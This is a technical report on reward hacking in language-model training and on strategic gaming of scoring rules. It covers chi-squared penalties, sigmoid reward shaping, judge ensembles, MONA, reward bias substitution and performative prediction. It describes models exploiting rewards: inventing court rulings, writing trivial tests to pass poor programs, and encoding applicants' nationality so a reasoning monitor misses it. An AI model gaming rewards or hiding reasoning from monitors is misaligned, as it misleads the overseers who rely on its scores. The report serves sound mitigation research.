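Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the reward models they tested in 2024. Starling 7B, one of these models, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a Llama model. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have diverged from the reference policy by 13 nats and gained less than 0.03 in reward. The theorem is even less of a concern for the tax firm, because its judge's marks stop at 100.

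However, light tails alone do not make a score safe. The outcome fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and Kwa and colleagues think this was probably because the errors depended on quality.

### Charging more for rare behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with one based on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which is the average over the new policy's outputs of

(new probability)/(old probability) − 1

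If training makes an answer 100 times as likely, that answer counts as log 100, or 4.6, in the KL average and as 99 in the χ² average.

They proved a lower limit on the improvement in the outcome. Let r be the correlation between S and Y under the reference policy, σ_S and σ_Y their standard deviations, and ΔS and ΔY the changes in their averages. Then

ΔY/σ_Y ≥ (1/r) · [ΔS/σ_S − √((1 − r²)·χ²)]

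The argument is short. On a common scale, the proxy equals r times the outcome plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the outcome. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise the average remainder by at most √χ². Any larger gain in the proxy must come from the outcome. This suggests maximising

E[S] − λ√χ², with λ = σ_S·√(1 − r²)

so a developer whose proxy correlates well with the outcome can use a weaker penalty.

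In the earlier example of the invented court rulings, r is 0.89 and λ is 7.0 marks. The optimal policy gives good answers 95% of the time and invented rulings 5% of the time. Its average quality is 77, and the formula guarantees at least 72. The best possible KL penalty reaches an average of only 71, because by the time most of the poor answers are gone, invented rulings have become too common.

The guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of r. The firm has a 5% chance of seeing no invented rulings among 300 random answers. If that happened, it would measure a correlation of exactly 1, set the penalty to zero and train the assistant to invent a ruling every time.

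Laidlaw and colleagues also changed what the penalty measures. They penalised changes in *occupancy*, which is how often each combination of situation and action occurs, because small changes in action can add up to a very different situation over many steps. One of their test policies gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, with a proxy reward that puts too much weight on the cost of the insulin. A policy that cuts every dose slightly stays close to the original in its actions, but the patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. In another test, a few autonomous cars managed traffic, with average speed as the proxy. Without a penalty, the cars learned to block the on-ramps so that motorway traffic could move freely.

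The table gives the average outcome, where higher is better. Traffic and insulin scores are in thousands.

| | Traffic | Insulin | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.4 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.4 | −599 | 9.2 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.8 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.9 |
| Trained on the outcome | −0.93 | −43.4 | not tested |

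In the insulin task, switching the penalty from actions to occupancy made a larger difference than switching from KL to χ², and a KL penalty on occupancy reached −48.9. For a chatbot that writes one reply, occupancy and actions are the same, so only the switch from KL to χ² could matter. The difference it made was smaller than the variation between runs with a KL penalty. The occupancy penalty needs an extra neural network to estimate how far the policy has moved. The researchers chose the strength of every penalty based on the outcome. Their theorem can rule out harm, but it doesn't guarantee that any policy improves on the original.

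A later paper, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), combines their definition of a correlated proxy with robust optimisation, which looks for the policy with the best worst-case outcome.

### Flattening the top of the reward

A developer can also change the reward so that very high scores earn little extra. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that a reward should have an upper limit and should rise quickly at first, then level off. Their method subtracts the score of a reference answer to the same prompt and applies a sigmoid:

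R = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S − S_ref)))

An answer that scores the same as the reference gets 0.5. Scoring one point above the reference adds 0.23, while going from five to six points above adds only 0.004.

The experiments compared several ways of changing the reward when training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. An automated judge, DeepSeek-V3, compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's. The win rates below are adjusted for answer length, and 50% means no change.

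| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged score | 0.1% |
| Score cut off one standard deviation from its running mean | 0.0% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the difference from a reference answer | 70.8% |

The second row shows that a limit isn't enough if it can move. As the model learned to get higher scores, the running mean rose, and so did the cut-off.

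Even a fixed limit on the reward does little to change which policy is optimal. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, KL-penalised training can multiply the odds of one answer against another by at most e^(1/β). At the penalty used in these experiments, β = 0.005, that limit is e²⁰⁰, too large to matter in practice. With a fixed reference answer, the sigmoid also leaves the order of answers unchanged, so best-of-n picks the same answer. The sigmoid's benefits must therefore come mainly from its effect on how training proceeds.

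The results for other training methods support this explanation. PPO uses a second network, the *critic*, to predict future reward, and very large rewards make the critic unstable. The sigmoid helped less under GRPO, which has no critic. It also made little difference to Qwen3-4B, which didn't collapse even with the original reward.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid hardly improves the best model reached during training. Its main advantage is that the model stays good for longer, which gives a developer more time to stop training. They suggest stopping when the reward levels off. In a check on 200 examples from a separate experiment, two of the researchers preferred the trained model's answer about 70% of the time, close to the judge's rate of 68.5%.

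A limit can also remove differences that matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to avoid a huge loss if its reward treated all large losses alike. A firm with oracle labels can base the shape of the curve on calibrated scores instead of choosing it in advance.

### Asking several judges

An optimiser that exploits a weakness in one reward model may not be able to exploit it in another. The firm could therefore train several reward models and give each answer the lowest of their scores, or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. If five models each accepted an invented ruling 20% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, all five would accept it only 0.03% of the time.

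Real judges make many of the same mistakes. When k judges have errors with the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the variance of their average error is

σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

At ρ = 0.5, five judges remove only 40% of the variance, and no number of judges can remove more than half. If none of the judges looks up court rulings, adding more won't help catch invented rulings.

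*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested groups of reward models on the language models of the time. Both kinds of group it tested beat a single reward model, but reward models from separate pretraining runs worked better together than ones that shared their pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning. Even the groups with separate pretraining left some exploits in place, because all their members made similar errors.

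Researchers have since tried to make sets of reward models more diverse and reduce the computation they need. According to the overview in *UMM-RM* (2025), some methods share one large network between several small scoring heads, while others add small trainable adapters to a common model, which protected better against exploitation. Another approach averages the weights of several reward models into one. When Fu and colleagues tested this with five reward models, the win rate was 60.7%, against 0.1% for a single unmodified model. Their sigmoid method did better in the same test with only one reward model.

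### Shorter horizons and fewer options

Some exploits need more than one step. Suppose the tax assistant first writes a checklist and then an answer, which the judge marks against that checklist. A correct checklist earns 10 points, whether it is thorough or trivial. The answer can then earn 60 points with a thorough checklist or 100 with a trivial one. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from both steps, so the assistant learns to write trivial checklists, which bring a total of 110 points instead of 70.

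Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training each step only on its own reward plus an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be later:

ordinary training: rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

MONA: rₜ + aₜ

Here γ is a discount on later rewards and a is the overseer's approval. If the overseer gives 5 points to a thorough checklist and 1 to a trivial one, the thorough checklist scores 15 and the trivial one 11, because the 100 points in the second step no longer count towards the first step's score. The overseer only needs to prefer plans that make sense, even if it doesn't recognise the exploit.

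The researchers built a similar task for Gemini 1.5 Flash, in which the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it wrote correct but trivial tests and got high rewards for poor programs. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its programs did much better on a separate set of high-quality tests. Karwowski and colleagues also found that, in their simulated worlds, the outcome fell less when the agents were short-sighted.

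MONA doesn't prevent exploits that need only one step, such as an invented ruling in a single answer. It also stops the assistant from discovering good long-term strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The overseer's approval must be a prediction, because multi-step exploits can return if the approval depends on what happened afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, but present it as preparation for systems whose strategies people can no longer follow.

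The most direct fix is to remove an exploit from the environment. If the tax assistant can insert citations only from a database of real rulings, it can't learn to invent one. In the earlier example with poor answers, good answers and invented rulings, maximising the mark would then produce only good answers, with a quality of 80. Similarly, the traffic planners could forbid cars to stop on a ramp. But a developer can remove only the exploits that somebody has found, and the assistant may still cite real rulings that don't apply.

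### Reward bias substitution

Blocking one way to exploit a reward can lead a model to find a different one. In another MONA task, a model decided on loan applications and earned more reward if it used the applicant's nationality. A monitor checked its written reasoning for mentions of nationality, but with ordinary training the model learned to encode the nationality in a form the monitor missed.

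Lamparth and colleagues study the same problem for known flaws in a reward, such as a preference for long answers. Long answers also tend to differ in other ways, such as how confident they sound. If a developer removes the reward for length, the optimiser can exploit one of these other features instead, which is called *reward bias substitution*.

In the length-penalty experiment mentioned earlier, they trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on the reward

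S(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens)/100

where S comes from an existing reward model. They used three values of λ, with four training runs for each.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

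Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the length penalty left confidence and open-ended accuracy at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the decline. The researchers explain that hedging takes words and reward models favour confident answers, so leaving out expressions of doubt shortens a model's answers and can raise its reward.

The experiment doesn't show that greater confidence reduced accuracy. Shorter answers may leave out reasoning that helps the model reach the right answer. Both effects could be present, and the researchers' definition of harmful substitution doesn't distinguish between them, because it requires only that another unwanted feature changes and the outcome gets worse.

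Their full classification depends on these two measurements, taken after training with and without the correction.

| Outcome | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Gets worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They add a separate category for corrections whose place in this table depends on which audit distribution the developer used to design them.

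### Why an audit can't tell these cases apart

Developers usually test a correction on a fixed collection of answers. A common type of correction estimates how much the score depends on length in that collection and subtracts the effect. This guarantees that no such dependence remains in the collection, so the test provides no evidence about the answers the model will write after training.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on the audit distribution can close this gap, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in it. When they keep the audit data, the score and the correction the same and vary only the reference policy, four choices of policy lead to four different outcomes.

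A simplified version of the argument uses three features of an answer: length, confidence and true quality. Suppose all three follow a joint normal distribution among the old assistant's answers to a question. KL-penalised training then shifts the average of each feature in proportion to its covariance with the reward. If the original reward contains the term w · length and the correction removes it, the average of any feature j changes by

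−(w/β) · Cov(length, j)

and the covariance is the one among the old assistant's answers. The table was calculated for this report with w/β = 1 and all features in standard deviations.

| Among the old assistant's answers, longer ones are | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse (covariance −0.3), equally confident | +0.3 | 0 | Successful correction |
| Worse (−0.3), less confident (−0.4) | +0.3 | +0.4 | Contaminated success |
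| Better (+0.3), equally confident | −0.3 | 0 | Overcorrection |
| Better (+0.3), less confident (−0.4) | −0.3 | +0.4 | Harmful substitution |

If the audit answers come from other models, they are the same in all four cases, so any statistic computed from them is the same too.

The theorem depends on this difference between the audit answers and the old assistant's answers. It applies to public benchmarks of reward models, which contain a fixed set of answers from various sources, but not in the same way to the tax firm, whose adviser marks the assistant's own answers. With unlimited labels for each question, the firm could weight those answers by exp(S/β) and calculate the quality of the optimal new policy before training. In practice a few rare answers would dominate the weighted average, and real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, so the firm would still have to look at the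 new answers.

Lamparth and colleagues also tested a published correction by Zeyu Huang and colleagues, which estimates the effect of length with a smooth curve and subtracts it. On one set of prompts, the average absolute correlation between reward and length across five reward models dropped from 0.316 to 0.037. But this figure pools answers to different prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models tended to score shorter answers higher after the correction, and for three of them this tendency was stronger than the original relation with length. When the corrected rewards were used to select among several drafts, quality fell for two reward models and rose for two others. In a separate test on maths problems, the correction lowered one reward model's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

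Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on such corrections. In five, the outcome fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from their own tests. Another twelve reported a better outcome after selection or training but didn't measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen didn't measure the outcome of the resulting policy at all. None of the 30 met their standard for a successful correction, but many of the corrections may work, since most of the works didn't include the measurements needed to tell.

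### Testing the answers that training produces

The researchers propose applying the corrected reward to a policy, through best-of-n or a short training run, and examining the new answers. A developer should measure the outcome as well as the answers' length, confidence and *sycophancy* (the tendency to agree with the user). The researchers also recommend repeating the test with a second, unrelated reference policy and reporting how the correction changed the scale of the rewards, because a change of scale acts like a change in β but doesn't show up in ranking accuracy.

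The paper proves that these measurements are enough to place a correction in the right cell of its table. The proof is almost immediate because the measurements are the quantities that define the cells. It assumes that the developer knows the outcome exactly and has a complete list of unwanted features. A real developer has noisy labels and a short list, so a clean result shows only that none of the listed features changed on average.

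A correlation between two features also doesn't predict how training on one will affect the other. In 14,375 answers from eight language models to people who had described their own bad behaviour, answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. Sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training experiment, even though a length penalty might favour these shorter answers.

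For the tax firm, most of these tests take little effort. A program can count words, and another model can rate how confident thousands of answers sound. Having the adviser check whether the advice has got worse takes much more work.

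## What changes when those being scored respond to the scoring rule?

In the methods above, the firm changes the answers itself, by selecting or training, but the freelancers it pays for template answers, the earlier example of adversarial Goodhart, change their own work in response to the scoring rule. The firm can recalibrate the judge's marks each time they adapt, or it can commit in advance to one rule that allows for their response. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that recalibrating leads to a less accurate rule than committing in advance.

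### Recalibrating after each response

Suppose the firm pays each freelancer according to its estimate of the quality of their templates, and bases the estimate on the judge's mark. Freelancers differ in the quality of their work, Y, and in their gaming ability, G, which is how easily they can add phrases that impress the judge without helping customers. If the estimate rises by b for every extra mark, a freelancer's mark is

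S = Y + bG

This follows if the cost of gaming grows with the square of the marks it adds. A steeper rule therefore brings more gaming, and a rule that ignored the marks would bring none. Only differences between freelancers matter, because the firm can subtract the average amount of gaming. So let Y and G be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The firm's estimate is bS, and its average squared error is

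E[(bS − Y)²] = (1 − b)² + b⁴

The first term is the cost of giving real quality too little weight, and the second is the cost of paying for gaming.

Before anyone games the marks, S equals Y, so calibration gives a slope of 1. Once the firm pays by that rule, every estimate is off by G and the loss is 1, the same as if the firm had ignored the marks and paid everyone the average. A new regression of quality on marks gives a slope of 1/(1 + b²), which is 0.5 when b is 1. The freelancers respond to this flatter rule by gaming less, so the next regression gives 0.8, and the one after that gives 0.61. The slope settles at 0.68, where a new regression on the data produced under the rule gives the same slope again.

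| Rule | Slope in use | Slope in the resulting data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the marks | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Calibrated on ungamed marks | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Recalibrated once | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.313 |
| Recalibrated twice | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.450 |
| Recalibrated three times | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.291 |
| Where recalibration settles | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.318 |
| Best rule chosen in advance | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.289 |

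Frankel and Kartik give the slopes in the last two rows for this case. The losses and intermediate steps are this report's own calculations. The third recalibration happens to come close to the best rule, but the firm has no reason to stop there, because recalibrating on the new data would raise the slope to 0.73.

### Why the better rule is deliberately miscalibrated

At a slope of 0.59, a freelancer who scores one mark above average does work that is 0.74 better than average, but the firm gives credit for only 0.59. An auditor would call the rule miscalibrated, but it is more accurate overall than the calibrated slope of 0.68. The loss is the sum of two errors. The first is the error that would remain even if the firm used the marks as well as possible. Gaming increases this error, which is 0.318 at a slope of 0.68 and 0.258 at 0.59. The second is the extra error from not using the marks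 that way, which is 0 at 0.68 and 0.031 at 0.59. The total loss is therefore 0.318 at 0.68 and 0.289 at 0.59.

Lowering the slope by 0.01 from its calibrated value of 0.68 reduces the first part by about 0.0064 and raises the second by only about 0.0004. Each further reduction of that size lowers the first part by less and raises the second by more, until the two effects balance at a slope of 0.59.

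Once the templates are written, though, the firm will be tempted to switch to a slope of 0.74, which would cut the loss from 0.289 to 0.258. If the freelancers expect the switch, they will game as much as a slope of 0.74 rewards, and the loss will be 0.370. A firm that can't credibly promise not to switch ends up at a slope of 0.68. According to Frankel and Kartik, so does a firm with many competitors. A bank that deliberately underuses credit data loses business to banks that don't, and a single college gains little by underusing test results when students prepare for the same test anyway.

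Frankel and Kartik prove that the best slope to commit to is lower than any positive slope at which recalibration could settle, whatever the correlation between quality and gaming ability. If the two are uncorrelated, the best slope is at least 79% of the settled one, so the correction is moderate. Committing can help much more when the worst performers are the best at gaming, as might happen with sellers who buy fake reviews for poor products. In the most extreme case, the committed rule is almost perfect, while recalibration does hardly better than ignoring the data.

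These results cover only linear rules and assume that the firm wants to estimate only quality. If it also values gaming ability, as an employer might when the same skill helps in later work, a steeper rule can be better. In the example above, the conclusion reverses once gaming ability makes up more than 38% of what the firm wants to estimate. A designer who cares about the effort people waste on gaming should choose an even flatter rule.

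### Stable and optimal points

Researchers in machine learning study the same problem for any model whose predictions change the data. *Performative Prediction* (2020) distinguishes two kinds of solution. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data z that arises when the model has parameters θ. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model does better on the data it produces:

θ_stable = argmin over θ of E[loss(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_stable)

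It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each model is tested on its own data:

θ_optimal = argmin over θ of E[loss(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A stable model performs best when the data stay fixed as the candidate model varies, while an optimal model performs best when the data change with the candidate. The slope of 0.68 is stable and the slope of 0.59 is optimal. By definition, an optimal model does at least as well as a stable one, but a stable model need not be optimal, nor an optimal model stable. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) compares the setting to a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and allows for how a follower will respond.

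Stable models are often close to optimal when the data respond only weakly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that with a stronger response, the only stable point can be the one with the *highest* loss, and the gap to the optimum can be arbitrarily large. For example, a shop chooses the size of its product range, θ, between 0 and 10. Demand is z = 0.75θ, because a larger range attracts more customers, and the shop's loss is ½θ² − zθ. If the shop takes current demand as given, its best choice is θ = z. Starting from 10, it therefore cuts the range to 7.5, then 5.6, and so on towards 0, the only stable point. But once the effect of the range on demand is included, the loss is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0 and lowest at 10, so the shop would have done best by keeping its original range.

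Recalibration also doesn't always settle on one slope. In the freelancer example, the firm would start alternating between two slopes once gaming was more than twice as strong for the same slope. If gaming were three times as strong, the firm would end up alternating between slopes of 0.87 and 0.13, with losses of 5.2 and 0.76 respectively. If it committed to one slope instead, the best choice would be one third, with a loss of 0.56.

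*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that rules with a threshold may have no stable point. Suppose the adviser checks a freelancer's templates whenever the firm predicts an error rate of at least 10%. The freelancer makes errors in 2% of templates when expecting a check and in 20% otherwise. Any prediction of at least 10% leads to checks and a true rate of 2%, while any lower prediction leads to no checks and a true rate of 20%, so no prediction comes true.

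To find an optimal rule, a developer must know how people will respond to rules not yet in use, and data collected under a single rule can't show this. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes methods that estimate how the loss changes with the rule, in one case by evaluating the loss for a sample of rules. Another approach is to measure how hard each behaviour is to fake.

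### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, took this approach with 1,557 people in Kenya. Lenders there use records of phone activity to decide how much credit to offer, and borrowers have learned which behaviour raises their limits. The researchers built an app that recorded participants' calls, texts and app use, and they paid participants according to those records.

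The "strategy-robust" method extends the linear model to many behaviours. Person i has natural behaviour xᵢ and a matrix of manipulation costs Cᵢ. Under a rule with weights b, their behaviour shifts to xᵢ + Cᵢ⁻¹b. The method chooses the weights that best predict the target from this shifted behaviour, whereas ordinary regression chooses them using xᵢ.

A simulation shows why the researchers didn't rely on retraining. They designed it to make standard methods fail by including one behaviour that was very informative but easy to fake. The figures are average squared errors.

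| Rule | If nobody games | If people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| Retrained once | 3.3 | 626 |
| Retrained three times | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| Retrained 1,000 times | 9.2 | 1.96 |
| Strategy-robust rule | 9.2 | 1.94 |
| Strategy-robust rule with wrong costs | 6.9 | 10.8 |

Here each retraining used the data from all earlier rounds. When retraining used only the latest round's data, the rule alternated between high and low weights on the easily faked behaviour. When the strategy-robust rule was given the wrong costs, two rounds of retraining reduced its error from 10.8 to 2.5, so the two methods can work together.

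To estimate the real costs, the researchers recruited smartphone owners in Nairobi and randomly assigned each a new challenge every week. One example in the online appendix of August 2026 paid 3 shillings for each text sent after 6 pm. In control weeks, people got a fixed payment, which gave them no reason to change their behaviour. The estimated costs imply that a typical participant would send about 29 extra texts a week if paid one US cent for each, but that the same rate for calls would produce only about two extra outgoing calls and one extra incoming call.

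The researchers then tested the finished rules by offering people up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they were high earners. Some were paid by a standard rule, fitted with LASSO regression, and others by a strategy-robust rule. The researchers also randomly chose who saw the formula and sliders showing what different behaviour would earn.

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), a later version of the paper, reports that disclosing the formula reduced the performance of the standard rules by 23% and that of the strategy-robust rules by 9.3%. The 2020 version put the reduction for the strategy-robust rules at about 8%. Anticipating the response therefore removed 59% of the loss from disclosure, but the standard error is 18.7 percentage points, so anything from about 22% to 96% is plausible.

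The benefit of the strategy-robust rule also depends on what it predicts. For income, the researchers' model predicts in the appendix that disclosure raises the standard rule's typical error from $3.57 to $3.88 and the strategy-robust rule's from $3.58 to $3.59. For intelligence, it predicts that disclosure hardly changes either rule's error, so the strategy-robust rule offers little benefit.

The researchers also tried to estimate the costs more cheaply by asking people how they would respond to hypothetical rewards. The rule based on these answers achieves about four fifths of the predicted improvement under disclosure for income, but none of it for intelligence.

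### Rewarding effort instead of gaming

In both the linear model and the Kenyan experiment, changing the measured behaviour doesn't change the outcome; sending more texts, for example, doesn't make anyone richer. But a student can raise an exam mark by studying or by cheating, and a freelancer can raise the judge's mark by researching the question properly. When some responses improve the outcome, a good rule would encourage those.

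In *Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior*, Kleinberg and Raghavan determine when a scoring rule can encourage useful effort rather than gaming. The work is based on their longer paper, *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018). In their model, people divide their effort between useful and useless activities, and the evaluator sees only the resulting scores. The answer depends on whether people could get the same scores with less effort by gaming.

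Suppose the firm has two measures of a template, the judge's mark and the share of customers who say it resolved their question. The table shows how many points an hour of each activity adds.

| Activity | Judge's mark | Question resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 6 | 5 |
| Impressive phrases | 10 | 0 |
| Unfounded reassurance | 0 | 8 |

If the firm pays only for the judge's mark, phrases earn more than research, and if it pays only for resolved questions, reassurance earns more than research. If it pays the same for a point on either measure, an hour of research earns 11 points, an hour of phrases 10 and an hour of reassurance 8. The firm can therefore get freelancers to do research by paying for both measures, though either would fail alone.

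Now suppose research adds only 4 and 3 points. A freelancer can get the same scores with 24 minutes of phrases and 22.5 minutes of reassurance, and has 13.5 minutes left to raise them further. So no rule that pays more for higher scores can make research the best choice, however complicated its formula. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any "reasonable" rule can induce the desired effort, a linear one can too.

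The firm would have to change the measures instead. If it checked citations automatically, so that an hour of phrases added only 5 points, freelancers would need 48 minutes of phrases and 22.5 minutes of reassurance, 70.5 minutes in total, to match an hour of research. With suitable weights, research would then be the best choice again.

These results assume that people always want a higher score and know how it depends on their effort. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies pass/fail rules, under which people invest only enough effort to be reasonably sure of passing. It also allows for people who don't fully know the rule or what affects the scores. A freelancer who wrongly believes that the judge rewards only length will write long answers regardless of the actual weights.

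### Secrecy, lotteries and additional measures

A firm that can't estimate the costs of gaming can still make gaming harder. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) discusses several ways to do this and the drawbacks of each. It offers arguments and examples but doesn't measure how well the methods work.

Secrecy is the simplest protection. Freelancers who don't know the formula can't aim at it, and may do what they think the firm wants. But people learn from the payments they receive, and staff may reveal the rule, so a secret measure works best if the firm uses it once and then replaces it, as schools do with exam questions. Secrecy also makes a rule seem unfair and may conflict with a legal duty to explain decisions. The 23% in Kenya gives some idea of how much secrecy can help at first. It doesn't show how quickly the protection fades, because the researchers made sure nobody faced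 a secret rule after seeing the formula for the same target.

Adding measures, which Manheim calls diversification, spreads the incentive and gives weight to things the original measure left out. For example, a school judged only on reading and arithmetic has a reason to cut art lessons. But every new measure costs money and needs its own check for loopholes. Testing more subjects also doesn't help if pupils cheat on every test.

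A firm can also choose the measure or its weights at random, which makes any one trick less profitable. But random weights reflect the firm's goals less well, and people may find the result unfair or lose motivation. The table, calculated for this report, applies the linear model to these choices, assuming that freelancers respond to their expected payment and that the firm commits to the best slope in each case.

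| How the firm scores the work | Loss |
|---|---|
| One measure | 0.289 |
| Average of two measures that need different tricks | 0.088 |
| One of those two measures, drawn by lot after the work | 0.141 |
| Average of two measures that the same trick raises | 0.289 |

The lottery does better than using a single known measure but worse than using both. It is most useful when measuring is expensive, because the firm has to collect only one of the two measures for each template.

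The firm can also leave some decisions until the work is finished, for example by discarding a measure that people have evidently gamed. Announcing this possibility beforehand makes gaming riskier. Manheim's main objection is that the people who choose the measure afterwards can favour whomever they like, so he suggests giving the decision to someone not directly involved. The delay also weakens the incentive, because nobody learns what counted until the end. A lottery with terms fixed in advance by the firm avoids the favouritism but not the delay.

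A firm can also cap the reward, just as developers cap the reward when training a model, by paying a fixed bonus for reaching a target. People may then stop trying once they reach the target.

### How far the analogy with a trained model goes

The linear model has an exact counterpart in training. Suppose the assistant's answers to each question vary in quality and in the number of impressive phrases, and the two are independent and normally distributed. Training on the reward bS with a KL penalty of weight β then raises the marks gained from phrases by bv/β on average, where v is the variance of those marks among the assistant's answers to that question before training. This variance corresponds to gaming ability in the linear model. It is larger for some questions than for others, so after training the judge overrates the answers to those questions most.

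A freelancer reads or guesses the scoring formula and works out a response, but a training algorithm needs only the scores of the answers the model has tried. It makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Hiding the formula from the model therefore gives little protection, because each reward reveals something about it. Choosing the formula's weights at random for each answer doesn't help much either. Over many answers the random differences cancel out, and the model still learns to maximise the average reward, only more slowly.

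Trial and error also limits the training algorithm, which can reinforce a trick only after the model has produced it, whereas a person can think of a trick that nobody has used before. The difference is smaller for models that can reason about how a task is graded, since they may think of a trick and try it on purpose.

The firm can't change how much effort it takes a freelancer to game the score, but with a model it can raise β or stop training. Freelancers respond to every new rule, whereas a model's answers stay the same if the firm recalibrates the judge's marks after training has stopped. The cycle of slopes from 1 to 0.5 to 0.8 can therefore occur with a model only if the firm trains it again on each recalibrated score.

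The firm also has less reason to miscalibrate the score deliberately when it is scoring a model. The freelancers' rule has to both estimate quality and set the incentive, because the firm pays what it estimates. With a model, the firm can train on a flatter reward and report quality using a separate, correctly calibrated rule. In the linear example, an incentive slope of 0.59 with a reporting slope of 0.74 gives a loss of 0.258 instead of 0.289.

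In the linear model, an incentive slope of zero gives the most accurate estimates, because marks that nobody games reveal quality perfectly. But the firm also trains the assistant to improve its answers, and with a slope of zero the assistant would learn nothing. The firm therefore has to accept some gaming in return for better answers, and how much it should accept depends on how far a stronger reward raises quality as well as marks.

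## How are calibration and shaping combined during training?

Calibration corrects only the errors that show up in the labels, so a firm might also want shaping to limit the damage from the rest. In the earlier example of the invented court rulings, the judge marked poor answers 40, good ones 70 and the rare ones with invented rulings 90. Their true qualities were 40, 80 and 10. The table, calculated for this report, gives the average quality of the optimal policy when the adviser spots the invented rulings, and when the adviser doesn't look them up and gives those answers 85.

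| | Adviser spots them | Adviser misses them |
|---|---|---|
| Raw marks, no penalty | 10 | 10 |
| Raw marks, KL penalty (β = 10) | 70 | 70 |
| Calibrated marks, no penalty | 80 | 10 |
| Calibrated marks, KL penalty (β = 10) | 79 | 77 |

The penalty lowers quality by one point if the labels are right and prevents a loss of 67 points if they are wrong. Even the wrong labels help, because they reduce an invented ruling's advantage over a good answer from 20 marks to 5, which is small enough for the penalty to counteract.

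### One round of training

A firm that wants both protections can train in rounds, each with the same six steps.

| Step | Error it addresses | If the firm skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Label answers from the current assistant | Old labels describe answers that the assistant no longer writes | The map may be wrong for the new answers |
| Calibrate the marks to those labels | Biases of the judge that the adviser can see | Training exploits biases that the firm could have corrected |
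| Choose a transform and a penalty | Errors that the labels missed | One missed error can take over, as in the third row above |
| Train for a limited distance | Errors that appear only as the answers change | Quality can collapse before anyone checks |
| Label a random sample of the new answers | A map that no longer holds | The firm sees the score rise and can't tell whether quality did |
| Recalibrate, tighten or stop | Too much pressure on a failing score | Training continues on a score that the audit has already rejected |

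As before, the adviser should mark several answers to each question. In the third step, the firm can use some of the labels to choose how hard to optimise. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) does this for an inference-time method, setting the method's weights to the values with the highest estimated true reward on a small labelled sample.

The distance limit in the fourth step guarantees little on its own. If quality lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that a policy K nats from the last audited one can differ from it in average quality by at most √(K/2). To guarantee a change of no more than 0.05, the firm would have to stop after 0.005 nats, but even best-of-2 uses 0.19. Any useful amount of training exceeds 0.005 nats, so the firm also needs the audit.

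The firm's next step depends on the audit's findings. If quality has risen but the calibrated score overstates it, the firm can recalibrate and carry on. If the score has risen much more than quality, a higher β or a shorter next round is safer. If quality has fallen, the firm should return to the last version that passed.

The score is a poor guide to when to stop training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that quality may start to fall before the reward levels off, which is when Fu and colleagues suggested stopping. The paper recommends a stopping rule based on evidence about quality that the optimiser can't influence.

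### How many labels an audit needs

The audit is the transport test from the section on calibration, repeated after every round. Suppose the residuals (the adviser's marks minus the calibrated scores) have a standard deviation of σ, and the firm wants to notice if their average moves by Δ. It needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ²/Δ²

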